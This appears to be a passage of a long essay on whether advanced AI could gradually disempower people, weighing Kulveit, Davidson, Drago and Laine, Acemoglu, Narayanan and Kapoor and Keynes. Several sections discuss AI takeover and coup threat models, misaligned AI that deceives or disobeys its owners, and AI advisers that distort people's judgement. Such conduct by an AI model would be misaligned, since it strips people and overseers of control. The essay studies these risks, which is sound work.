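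Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* add that there is no obviously right way to divide the gains from cooperation, so the parties can quarrel over their shares. A leader might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power followed by handing everything to his AI. If enough leaders did this, the others would have to compete with them in the meantime.

Davidson tried to build the best version of the argument and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their systems for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks, so companies stop spending money on making it truthful. Those who worry about the future stay out of the AI business on principle, so they own less of it each year. Warnings are available, but the people who most need them take them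 as insults. People in this world could have all the evidence they needed and still not act on it.

### Whether owners and voters would still set the goals

Davidson points out that if AI did all the work and wages disappeared, all income would come from capital, which people own. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax whatever AI earned for itself. He agrees that this could leave very few people with economic power, and that governments would lose a reason to look after everyone else, a danger known as the "intelligence curse". But some humans would still hold power. He guesses that all of humanity losing power, with AI doing what its owners intend, is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with goals of its own.

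Kulveit answers that ownership is only as safe as the state that enforces it. A worker robbed of her savings can go on earning, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no income left if her shares are taken. People may also own things in name but have little say over them. His example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from customs collectors of about the thirteenth century. The king once had much say over what they collected and could spend the money himself. The office still works in the king's name, but he no longer decides anything about it.

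The comparison with kings illustrates well that a ruler can keep formal power while losing real power, but it is weaker evidence that this happens quietly. Charles I fought his Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later kings, who had those examples to consider, gave up their powers more peacefully. A modern president who saw that he was losing control of the government might also resist.

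Kulveit doubts that a handful of people control states and large companies even now. A chief executive often serves the company more than it serves him, and he can lose his job if he stops. AI built to serve an institution would also serve the institution's interests, and might leave the people at the top to sign whatever it produced. Davidson replies that these people would have access to truthful AI, which would warn them in time to change its instructions. The disagreement is partly about who could give those instructions. A president who could personally redirect every government system would be close to a dictator, but without that power some of the state would be outside his control.

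Davidson also doubts that AI could stay only slightly misaligned for long. *Gradual Disempowerment* is most convincing if AI neither plots against people nor serves them perfectly. Davidson expects companies to set millions of AI systems to work on that flaw, which would then either disappear or turn out to be deliberate deception, a different danger. Kulveit thinks people could lose control even if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, because developers want to beat their competitors.

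Davidson argues that buying power will protect culture as well, because people with money will decide what sells, and those who choose culture that is good for them will prosper and be copied. Kulveit replies that culture shapes people's tastes, and that social media accounts run by people with almost no money already influence the opinions of some of the richest people in the world. Both are probably right to a degree, since people can choose what to read, but much of what they like comes from what they have read before.

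### How good the machines have to be

The argument is weaker if AI can do most jobs but not all. If data centres still needed human electricians, the electricians could switch them off, and the threat of a strike would give them great bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that harm can start before people lose all influence, because even incremental improvements in AI can weaken people's hold on the systems they depend on. This is a fair answer about relative disempowerment, since most people would lose bargaining power even if the electricians gained it. It works less well for the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control permanently, because that requires AI to compete in nearly every role that gives people leverage.

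*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual accounts, including a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, assume uninterrupted technological progress. A process that takes decades has to get through wars, recessions and changes of government, some of which it might cause. *The AI Layoff Trap* strengthens this objection. If automation destroyed enough demand to ruin firms, those firms would stop buying AI, and investors might stop paying for better versions. But an interruption might not restore people's control, because firms that automate during a slump often do not rehire afterwards, and people who have spent ten years out of a profession may no longer be able to practise it.

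### Which claims are testable

*The AI Layoff Trap* makes the clearest prediction. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so if profits fell across an industry during mass layoffs, that would be a sign of the trap. The effect should be largest where many small firms compete. The economists Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Layoffs alone prove little, because one firm can gain from automating whether or not there is a trap. The payments company Block, for example, cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. The two economists say the test needs faster and larger job losses than had yet occurred.

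Researchers can look for three of the four pressures in ordinary statistics. They can check whether firms with more competitors adopt AI sooner, whether adoption is faster where taxes on wages are higher, and whether employers cut training before AI can do the jobs that workers are being trained for. To test explicit control, they could check whether a change of government still changes what automated agencies do.

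*Who's in Charge?* (2026) starts with individuals. It studies how people use chatbots in practice and looks for "situational disempowerment", in which relying on AI distorts someone's view of reality, gives her value judgements that are not really her own, or pushes her to act against her values. Taking advice does not count by itself, since the advice may be good. Competition connects this work to *Gradual Disempowerment*, because if teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone while producing work that people alone would not have endorsed, the economy would reward the distortion.

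*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally defines how much an AI adviser disempowers one person. Her disempowerment is what she could have achieved without the adviser minus what she can now expect to achieve, both judged by her original goals. If she could have reached 60 alone and can now expect 45, her disempowerment is 15. A good adviser can bring the figure below zero. As the adviser's influence grows, the amount she could secure while ignoring its messages can shrink, which leaves her with "goals intact and hands tied". The measure does not yet cover an adviser that changes her goals, although Kulveit's argument about culture is mostly about changes of that kind.

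The claim that people would lose control permanently is the hardest to test, and calling the loss a catastrophe depends on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people can delegate a great deal and still be able to take it back. Showing permanent disempowerment would require separate evidence that authority had moved to AI, that people had lost meaningful influence as a result, and that no realistic way of restoring it remained. Nobody can observe permanence in advance, but an organisation can find out whether it can still reverse course. A hospital or a tax office, for example, could turn off its AI for a week and see whether its staff could do the work.

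## The case that the danger lies with owners and rulers

When a supermarket replaces 300 cashiers with machines, the cashiers lose their wages and their power to strike, but the owners lose nothing and probably gain. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about a future in which even the owners end up like the cashiers. Other writers think the danger lies with the people who own or command the machines, because those people will no longer need anyone else.

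The economist Daron Acemoglu blames companies for choosing to build technology that replaces workers. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine fear that any government or company that gets its income from AI will stop investing in people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar fear that a small group could use AI to seize control of a state.

### Choosing what to build

Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, defended human agency in a May lecture at Oxford, *Reclaiming Humanity in the Age of AI* (2024). According to the abstract published by the Global Priorities Institute, one of the hosts, human agency is threatened by a growing habit of valuing people for a single kind of talent, the analytical skill that universities teach, and by the way companies design digital technology, and now AI, to do without people. Acemoglu thinks these attitudes reinforce each other, presumably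 because anyone who values people mainly for analytical skill will see a machine with more of it as better than most people.

He argues that workers without degrees have already fallen behind in income, status and political voice, and that the pursuit of AGI will make this worse. He may be wrong about who loses next. An article in The New Republic on workers displaced by AI gives the examples of a paralegal, a management consultant and a database contractor, most of whom probably went to university. But his broader argument still holds, because graduates who lose their work also lose some control over their lives.

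Economists often assume that firms will hire more workers and bid up wages when technology makes them more productive. Acemoglu calls this the "productivity bandwagon" and denies that it is automatic. In *Power and Progress*, a Markus' Academy talk on his book with Simon Johnson, he argues that shared prosperity requires technology that makes workers more productive and institutions that give them a share of the gains.

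Suppose ten clerks at an insurance company settle 1,000 claims a week, 100 each. A program that settles 900 claims without help leaves work for one clerk. Output per clerk has risen tenfold, but the company has no reason to hire a second. A different program finds the relevant documents, so that each clerk can settle 150 claims. If the company has a backlog or can attract more customers, each clerk is worth more to it, and it may hire more of them. If it has only 1,000 claims to settle, it needs just seven clerks, so a tool that helps clerks work can still eliminate jobs.

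Acemoglu told the podcast Social Science Bites that the weaving machines the Luddites objected to were good for factory owners but less good for the workers whose wages fell. When the interviewer replied that everyone now has cheap clothes, he said he did not want people to go back to making them by hand. He wants to know which machines help workers and under what conditions. In a lecture for UNESCO, published by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques as *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024), he suggested asking when technological progress can build shared prosperity rather than whether it can.

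An insurer may have little choice but to buy the cheaper program once its rivals have. Acemoglu's argument is stronger for the companies that decide which programs to develop. OpenAI, for example, aims to build AGI, so it has already chosen to replace people. But AI companies also compete, and they are unlikely to choose differently unless investors, customers or governments reward them for it.

### From junior jobs to the state budget

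*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) begins with a large office in 2030, where an AI system can do any junior employee's tasks 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better. The system costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee. Few firms would dismiss all their junior staff at once, because the system would still make mistakes and mass layoffs look bad. Most would hire fewer people instead.

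A hiring freeze would be enough to empty a firm's lowest ranks over time. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, and each year a fifth of those remaining leave or are promoted. If it stops hiring, it will have 80 after one year, 51 after three and 33 after five, without dismissing anyone.

Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement", because it moves up from the many junior posts at the bottom of a firm to the few senior ones at the top. As AI improves, it takes over the work of middle managers, and the firm uses a recession or a bad quarter as an occasion to lay them off. Eventually only the top executives remain, and in a few firms the board replaces them too. Drago and Laine admit that this last stage is speculative and that regulation, unions, high costs or sceptical managers could slow the process. They expect robots to take over physical work later, as the technology improves.

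The New Republic argues that steelworkers and mill workers could organise because they shared a craft, a workplace and an opponent, whereas AI eliminates jobs before the people affected can see themselves as a group. The young people the firm in the example did not hire may never meet, and they cannot strike against a firm that never employed them.

Money would also become more powerful. Rich people now struggle to turn money into results, because talent is rare and hard to recognise, and the best mathematician may not want to work on an investor's problem. But an investor could run as many copies of an AI mathematician as he could pay for, and assign them even dull work. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of companies without finding a human founder. Drago and Laine fear that people born without money would then have almost no way to rise, while somebody else might be powerful because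 an uncle once worked at OpenAI.

Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to governments. The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold if other countries come to depend on AI companies for similar shares of their revenue. A government in that position would gain little revenue by paying for schools. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the state would have less reason to employ them.

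Companies need ordinary customers in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs, but Drago and Laine argue that companies and governments could instead trade land, energy, compute and robots among themselves. Rich owners would provide some of the demand by pursuing projects such as settling Mars. Cafés would fail in such an economy, but landlords and power companies would do better than ever.

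If Drago and Laine are right, governments would lose one reason to look after people, but they have others. Drago and Laine themselves say that powerful organisations care about people partly because people can vote them out or threaten their rule. A pensioner may cost the state more than she pays in tax, and she still gets her pension. The intelligence curse would therefore have to weaken people's votes as well as their earning power. Drago and Laine think competition between countries could have some of this effect, since a government that taxed AI to support its citizens might fall behind one that did not.

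### Ruling without soldiers and officials

Drago and Laine take an older example of concentrated power from research on ancient warfare. Because bronze was scarce, only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. When people learned to work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became more equal. Military AI could reverse this, because an army of machines would need few people.

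Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize or keep control of a state without relying on soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help.

Suppose a plot needs 200 officers, each of whom has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is less than 2 per cent. If AI reduces the number of officers to ten, the chance rises to 82 per cent. These figures are exact only if the officers act independently, and real officers influence each other, but a plot that needs fewer people is generally less likely to be exposed.

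AI could also make some coups harder. A government could program the army's machines to accept orders only from particular people, so that a rebellious general could not use them. Drago and Laine are unsure whether this would outweigh the advantage to plotters of needing fewer accomplices. But it would not restrain a president whose orders the machines accepted.

For a coup of this kind, AI would have to replace only enough soldiers and officials to carry it out, so people could become politically redundant while most of them still had jobs.

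In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson says he worries more about coups than about a slow concentration of power, because a coup would leave power in fewer hands. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that the gradual routes might be just as dangerous. She wants to extend checks and balances to AI, for example by giving several branches of government access to the best systems. Otherwise, a court investigating a president might have to rely on an AI that the president controlled.

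### Ownership, taxes and tools

The New Republic proposes making displaced workers owners of the machines that replaced them. US senator Bernie Sanders has a broader proposal, a law that would move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund modeled on Norway's oil fund. The fund would pay every American a dividend.

The size of the dividend would depend on how valuable AI companies became. If they were worth $10 trillion and paid out 3 per cent a year, the fund's half would bring in $150 billion, or about $440 for each of 340 million Americans. Norway's fund holds more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and 3 per cent of that is over $9,000. An American fund would need about $100 trillion to hold as much per person. It could grow that large if AI did nearly all the work, but the dividend could not replace many wages until long after people had started losing them.

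The main objection to shared ownership is political, and The New Republic concedes most of it. The people who need the fund are scattered and unorganised, and they will have less influence as more of them lose their jobs. Even if the fund were created in time, later governments could abolish it. Holding half the stock would also make the state an owner that relied on AI for income, which is what Drago and Laine fear. Giving the shares directly to individuals would avoid this, but people who had just lost their wages might have to sell them. Neither plan would help a redundant translator in another country.

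A tax on wealth would leave the companies in private hands and reclaim part of the owners' gains, but the rate might need to be high. If owners earn 10 per cent a year on their fortunes and spend almost none of it, while the economy grows by 5 per cent, the tax has to take about 5 per cent of each fortune every year just to stop the owners' share from growing.

The main objection to such a tax is that governments competing to develop AI would be trying to attract the same people they had to tax. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which found that large reductions had come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. Its evidence comes from economies that still needed workers, so it does not rule out a different result when most voters have lost their wages. Data centres are also harder to move than bank accounts,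 which gives the countries that host them some power to tax their owners.

Acemoglu would rather change the technology, and Drago and Laine agree. They want developers to build tools that advise, find information or carry out parts of a task while a person sets the goal and handles exceptions. They also want AI to be cheap. A system that costs $20,000 a year can replace an employee, but few employees could afford one to compete with their former employer.

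The main objection to this remedy is that it may not last. Developers could eventually turn the assistant into a replacement, and Drago and Laine say they are trying to gain time. They hope people would use the extra years to acquire skills, businesses and a share in the AI economy. In April 2025 they cited the success of Cursor, a coding tool that kept the programmer in charge. They also used data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, to estimate that it would be almost seven years before AI could do month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability.

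The seven-year estimate assumed that the length of task AI could complete would double about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and at that rate the same progress would take about three years. The New Republic reports that in early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents that "basically didn't work before December" could now get through large tasks. An experienced engineer described his own job as "more like an AI manager".

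Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets, holding shares or sitting on company boards. People would remain the legal owners of companies, but they might make few of the decisions.

### Whether owners stay in charge

The fear of owners and rulers makes sense only if they can control the AI they rely on. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post that maps research on the subject, states this assumption and calls it "a tall ask". Owners could direct companies and armies without anyone's help if AI did what they wanted, but otherwise they might be the last people to lose power. A profile of the same name by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, notes that some of the conditions that could let AI seize power could also let the people controlling AI seize it.

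Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* uses the history of aristocracy to argue that owning capital is not enough to keep power. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and seemed well placed to keep their power. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor or irrelevant, in many countries without violence. Countries where aristocrats stayed in control tended to industrialise less and fall behind. Millidge thinks people who lived off the work of AI would be a new aristocracy and could decline in the same way.

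But the aristocrats owned land while factories were becoming more important, whereas the owners in Drago and Laine's account would own the AI itself. The aristocrats also lost power to people who wanted it, such as manufacturers and voters. An obedient AI manager would not seek power. Millidge's comparison works better as a warning about owners who stop understanding how their wealth is produced. An heir who knows nothing about his company can still dismiss its AI manager, but he may have to rely on another AI to judge whether he should.

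Rulers who used AI to replace their human helpers would be especially vulnerable to it. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. The officers who might have betrayed the plot could also have noticed that the machines were disobeying. A plotter who succeeded without them might therefore rule alone briefly before losing power to his own machines.

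The disagreement affects what governments should do now. People who mainly fear that AI will escape control often want to restrict it to a few secure projects. Drago and Laine think this is the most likely way to bring about the intelligence curse, because whoever ran those projects would control both the technology and most of the economy. They prefer to spread AI widely and build defences against its misuse, and they argue that a rogue AI would find it harder to take over a world where many people had capable AI. Their argument depends on AI improving gradually. If one system could improve itself very quickly, weaker systems might offer little protection.

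An unprofitable order from an owner would help to show whether owners were still in charge. Suppose the owner of a company run by AI orders it to give a tenth of its compute to hospitals, against the AI's advice. If Davidson is right, the hospitals will get the compute. If Kulveit is right, the company may reduce the order to a pilot scheme, investors may remove the owner, or he may never think of giving the order because all his information comes from systems built to make the company grow. One case would prove little, but researchers could compare many companies before and after a change of owner. Ownership would still matter if, for example, a company soon behaved differently after a charity bought it from a hedge fund, but it would not matter much if companies behaved alike whoever owned them.

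Competition complicates the test. An owner with ten strong rivals might be unable to afford the whim even if his AI obeyed him completely, whereas a monopolist could indulge it for years. Owners would probably have the most freedom to direct their machines where they had the fewest competitors, and everyone else would then depend on what those few owners wanted.

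## The case that people will still be needed

Owners and rulers could do without other people only if machines could replace nearly all of them. Sceptics doubt this will happen, or at least that it will happen soon. They argue that economies create new tasks as machines take over old ones, that institutions are slow to use new technology, and that people will pay for some services because a person provides them.

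### New tasks for old

When James Watt improved the steam engine, mine owners used it to replace the older engines that pumped water out of their pits, along with the crews who tended them. According to an essay in the magazine Persuasion, the improved engine also let miners dig deeper and textile mills operate away from rivers, and engineers went on to build steamships and railways. The railways created new jobs, such as driving locomotives and mending track, and the mills gave many women their first chance to earn a wage.

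Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain changes in the labour share, the share of income that goes to workers, by two opposing effects. The labour share falls when machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect), and rises when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect).

Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks that each earn the same income, and people do 60 of them, so labour's share of income is 60 per cent. If machines take over ten of those tasks, labour's share falls to 50 per cent. If ten of the machines' tasks then become obsolete and are replaced by ten new ones that only people can do, labour's share returns to 60 per cent, though the people doing the new tasks may not be the ones who lost the old ones.

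Reinstatement has been large in the past. About 60 per cent of American jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But that change took 78 years, an average of less than 0.8 percentage points a year. If machines took over 2 per cent of all work every year, new professions would have to appear about two and a half times as fast to keep up. This comparison is rough because it leaves out new tasks within old professions. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that reinstatement had weakened over the three decades before they wrote, while displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing. New tasks may therefore not appear fast enough to replace the work that machines take over.

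AI is already creating some work for people. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), 14 per cent of small businesses reported that customers now paid them to fix AI's output. This work will last only as long as AI keeps making mistakes that people can fix.

The main difficulty for this argument is Skidelsky's objection that AGI could take the new jobs as well as the old ones. In the example, machines would do the ten new tasks too, and the labour share would stay at 50 per cent until machines took over the rest. The Persuasion essay replies that people will always notice something that could be better, however much machines do for them, and that this keeps them involved in creating value. People never seem to run out of wants, but wanting something creates work for somebody else. If a man wants lights in his garden and a machine can design, install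 and repair them, he contributes only the money to pay for them, and he needs an income to do that.

According to the argument from new tasks, people will not become redundant as long as machines fall short of AGI, and two centuries of history support this. If machines reached AGI, new tasks would only delay redundancy for as long as machines took to learn each one.

### What machines can do and what firms use

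Even AGI would not replace anyone until employers put it to work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change the world as electricity did, profoundly but gradually. They expected the large economic and social effects to come "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

They distinguish the invention of a technology from innovation, which turns it into something useful, and diffusion, in which people adopt it. The law journal Jotwell gives the example of legal research. A better language model is an invention, a research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. The firms may first have to retrain their staff, change how they bill clients and decide who is to blame for a wrong citation, none of which a better model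 would do for them.

Their prediction allows for AI to keep improving, as it has. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person 320 minutes. By May 2026, METR estimated the equivalent figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and few employers would accept a 50% failure rate. Still, the length of tasks AI could complete at this rate had roughly tripled in half a year.

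AI use grew much more slowly. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any part of their work in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 19.5 per cent in early May 2026 and 25 per cent by 1 November, according to Kent Applied's running table of the answers, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If the share kept rising by nearly 8 points a year, every firm would be using AI in about ten more years.

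The latest of these figures are slightly uncertain. On 19 October, in response to a presidential order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

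Other ways of counting give much higher figures. The Census figure counts each firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms had 32 per cent of employees. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Workers may also use AI without their employer's knowledge. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of individuals were using generative AI for work in late 2025.

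However, many of these firms and workers use AI only a little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which draws on business spending records, found that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, while the top 1 per cent spent a median of $10,200 per employee. A few firms may therefore already be finding out how far AI can replace people, even though averages would not show it.

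Some barriers to diffusion can also fall quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in September 2025 that almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. But the next version of ChatGPT chose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without people having to spend years learning a new habit.

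Other barriers last for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. This is probably partly because airlines cannot switch to a competing air traffic control provider. Clients of a slow law firm, however, can move to a faster one, so its lawyers may lose their jobs even if the firm never buys any AI.

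Slow diffusion therefore delays redundancy without preventing it. A delay of ten or twenty years would matter a great deal to people who could use it to retrain, save or change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict more than a delay, because they think many limits on AI lie outside the technology and would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

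### Writing software and releasing it

Software is the hardest test for the sceptics, because AI is further along there than in most other work and few regulations restrict it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the person; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone.

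Developers who used all three kinds of tool produced far more code, but the gains shrank at every step towards a finished product.

| What the developers produced | Amount with AI tools, compared with 1 without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

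Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, while releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do. Another developer has to read each change, ask for corrections and decide whether to accept it, so the amount to read grows in proportion to the code that agents write. Somebody also has to decide when a product is ready.

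They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two would be like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. At a very high number, either could do the whole job. If *X* is AI's contribution to one stage of the work, *H* is human effort, and both count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). When *X* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. If *H* stays at 1, doubling *X* raises output to 1.21, and no increase in *X*, however large, could raise it above about 1.26.

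This calculation holds only if people keep their part. If AI could also review the code and decide when to release it, the limit would disappear. Demirer and colleagues inferred the elasticity from how the gains shrank, but the gains could also have shrunk because much of the extra code was not worth releasing. They found more new apps in the big app stores, but no increase in how much people used new apps. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not yet found them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

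Even a 30 per cent gain in developers' productivity could lead to job losses, because a company that wanted no more releases than before would need about 23 per cent fewer developers.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software engineering as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which engineers decide what to build, build it, and then test it and take responsibility for it. AI has taken over much of the building, but deciding and delivering need people who understand the users, the business and the existing code. Supervising AI also takes effort, and Willison has reported being mentally exhausted from it by 11 in the morning.

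They also dispute that AI caused the job cuts at Block, which its chief executive presented as a sign of what was coming. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who quit reported seeing "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

Better AI will not remove the need for people to make decisions, they argue, because when one firm can leave a decision to AI, its competitors can too. Firms will then compete on harder decisions, which people still have to make. This argument holds only as long as there is always a harder decision that people make better than machines. AGI would make those decisions too, so the argument has the same weakness as the argument from new tasks.

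Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to become something like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because a port with cranes needs far fewer operators than it once needed dockers. They answer that demand for software will keep growing. Farm work collapsed when farmers got machines because people can eat only so much, but the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and the number of American programmers has risen from almost none in 1950 to millions. They may be right about software, but other office work could easily be more like farming, since a company has only one set of accounts to file however cheap accounting becomes.

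The last argument for this view is that societies can use law and professional rules to keep people accountable, even if the technical obstacles to replacing them go away. For example, a law could require a qualified engineer to approve a hospital's software. That would protect her job and give her real authority. But the hospital could run as well without her, so she would be redundant in the strict sense, and she would keep her authority only as long as politicians kept the law.

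### Paying for a person

Chess programs have been better than the best human players for decades, yet people still watch humans play. Some services have value partly because a person provides them, and a machine cannot gain that value by getting better at the task. Of the small businesses in the PYMNTS survey, 23 per cent said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, and 21 per cent had advertised the human touch or planned to.

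These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A business could count itself in the 23 per cent after gaining a single such customer, and the figure does not measure how much extra the customers paid, if anything. Their reasons for wanting a person also matter, because somebody who hires a human bookkeeper to avoid AI's mistakes will leave when it stops making them, while somebody who pays for a visitor to sit and talk with her father may never want a machine instead.

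The Persuasion essay gives care as its main example. The United States is short of people to look after children, the old, the disabled and the dying, and the work depends on empathy and trust. If AI handled the scheduling and paperwork, carers would have more time for the people they look after, and more families could afford a carer. The essay predicts that demand for human care would grow as a result.

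But a job can require a lot of human judgement without anyone insisting that a human do it. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI* (2026), the Financial Times journalist Sarah O'Connor talks about Petr, who translates subtitles from English into Czech. Czech has a formal and an informal word for "you", so Petr has to decide how well two characters know each other and when in a series they would switch. AI is already disrupting his profession. Viewers never meet the translator, and most would not know whether a person had done the work.

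Meeting the customer is not always enough to keep people needed either. Small firms that often use AI told PYMNTS that they had lost an estimated 7 per cent of their revenue because customers now used AI instead of their services. In Ramp's data, customer support departments' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8 per cent in June 2026 to 13.3 per cent in October. If much of that spending went on chatbots, as Ramp suspects, many companies are betting that customers with a billing problem do not much mind whether they talk to a person.

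Price limits the preference further. Suppose a family has £100 a week for an elderly mother's care. A human carer costs £20 an hour, so the family can buy five hours. If a machine costs £2 an hour, the same money buys 50. Most families would probably mix the two, perhaps buying three hours of company from a person and 20 hours of help from a machine. The carer keeps some of her work because the mother wants her there, but she loses two hours a week, and she could lose more if the machine became good company.

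On this argument, people become redundant only in work where nobody cares who does it. It is the only one of the three arguments that could still hold after AGI, since even a machine that did everything better would not be a person. But it depends on customers having money. If most people lost their wages, carers, musicians and teachers would depend on state support or on customers who lived off capital.

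## The case for welcoming a life without necessary work

Some economists and philosophers think being unneeded is a gain for anyone whose income and freedom are secure. Many people with jobs would quit tomorrow if they could keep the pay, and these thinkers believe they would be right to. Both groups would disagree with the sceptics, who see it as good news that people will still have to work.

### Keynes's forecast

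Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* during a slump and asked his readers to look past it to about 2030. Most of his case rests on compound growth. If the world's capital grew by 2 per cent a year, it would increase by half in twenty years and about sevenfold in a hundred. Technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1 per cent a year. He predicted that people in advanced countries would live between four and eight times as well as in 1930, which requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

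Keynes divided human needs into absolute and relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have, but they feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs makes them superior to others. He conceded that relative needs might have no limit, but he thought that if there were no major wars or population increases, people would soon satisfy their absolute needs and then prefer to spend their energy on something other than getting richer.

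Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour week partly because he expected that, for ages to come, everybody would need to do some work to be contented. The work that was left would be shared out in three-hour shifts.

Keynes still dreaded the age of leisure, and expected something like a general "nervous breakdown". The rich had reached it first, and he thought most of those without duties or ties had "failed disastrously" to find a use for it. He quoted the epitaph of a charwoman who planned to do nothing for ever in a heaven where other people would do the singing. Keynes thought life there would be tolerable only for the singers, and that few people could sing.

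But Keynes also thought people overrated purpose. A purposive man, he wrote, does not love his cat but his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens, so he never enjoys anything he has. Keynes hoped that with practice people would learn to take pleasure in the present and would regard the love of money as a slightly disgusting illness.

### Why hours did not fall

Friedman (2015) points out in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* that Keynes made two forecasts, one about productivity and one about hours. The productivity forecast has done well. Skidelsky puts living standards in rich countries at four or five times their 1930 level. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates in *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, that people work only "maybe 25%" less.

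These figures give a rough estimate of the free time people gave up for higher incomes. Suppose a worker in 1930 worked 48 hours a week, and her counterpart today works 36 hours for five times the income. Today's worker earns nearly seven times as much per hour, so she could cut her week to fifteen hours and still live about twice as well as the worker in 1930.

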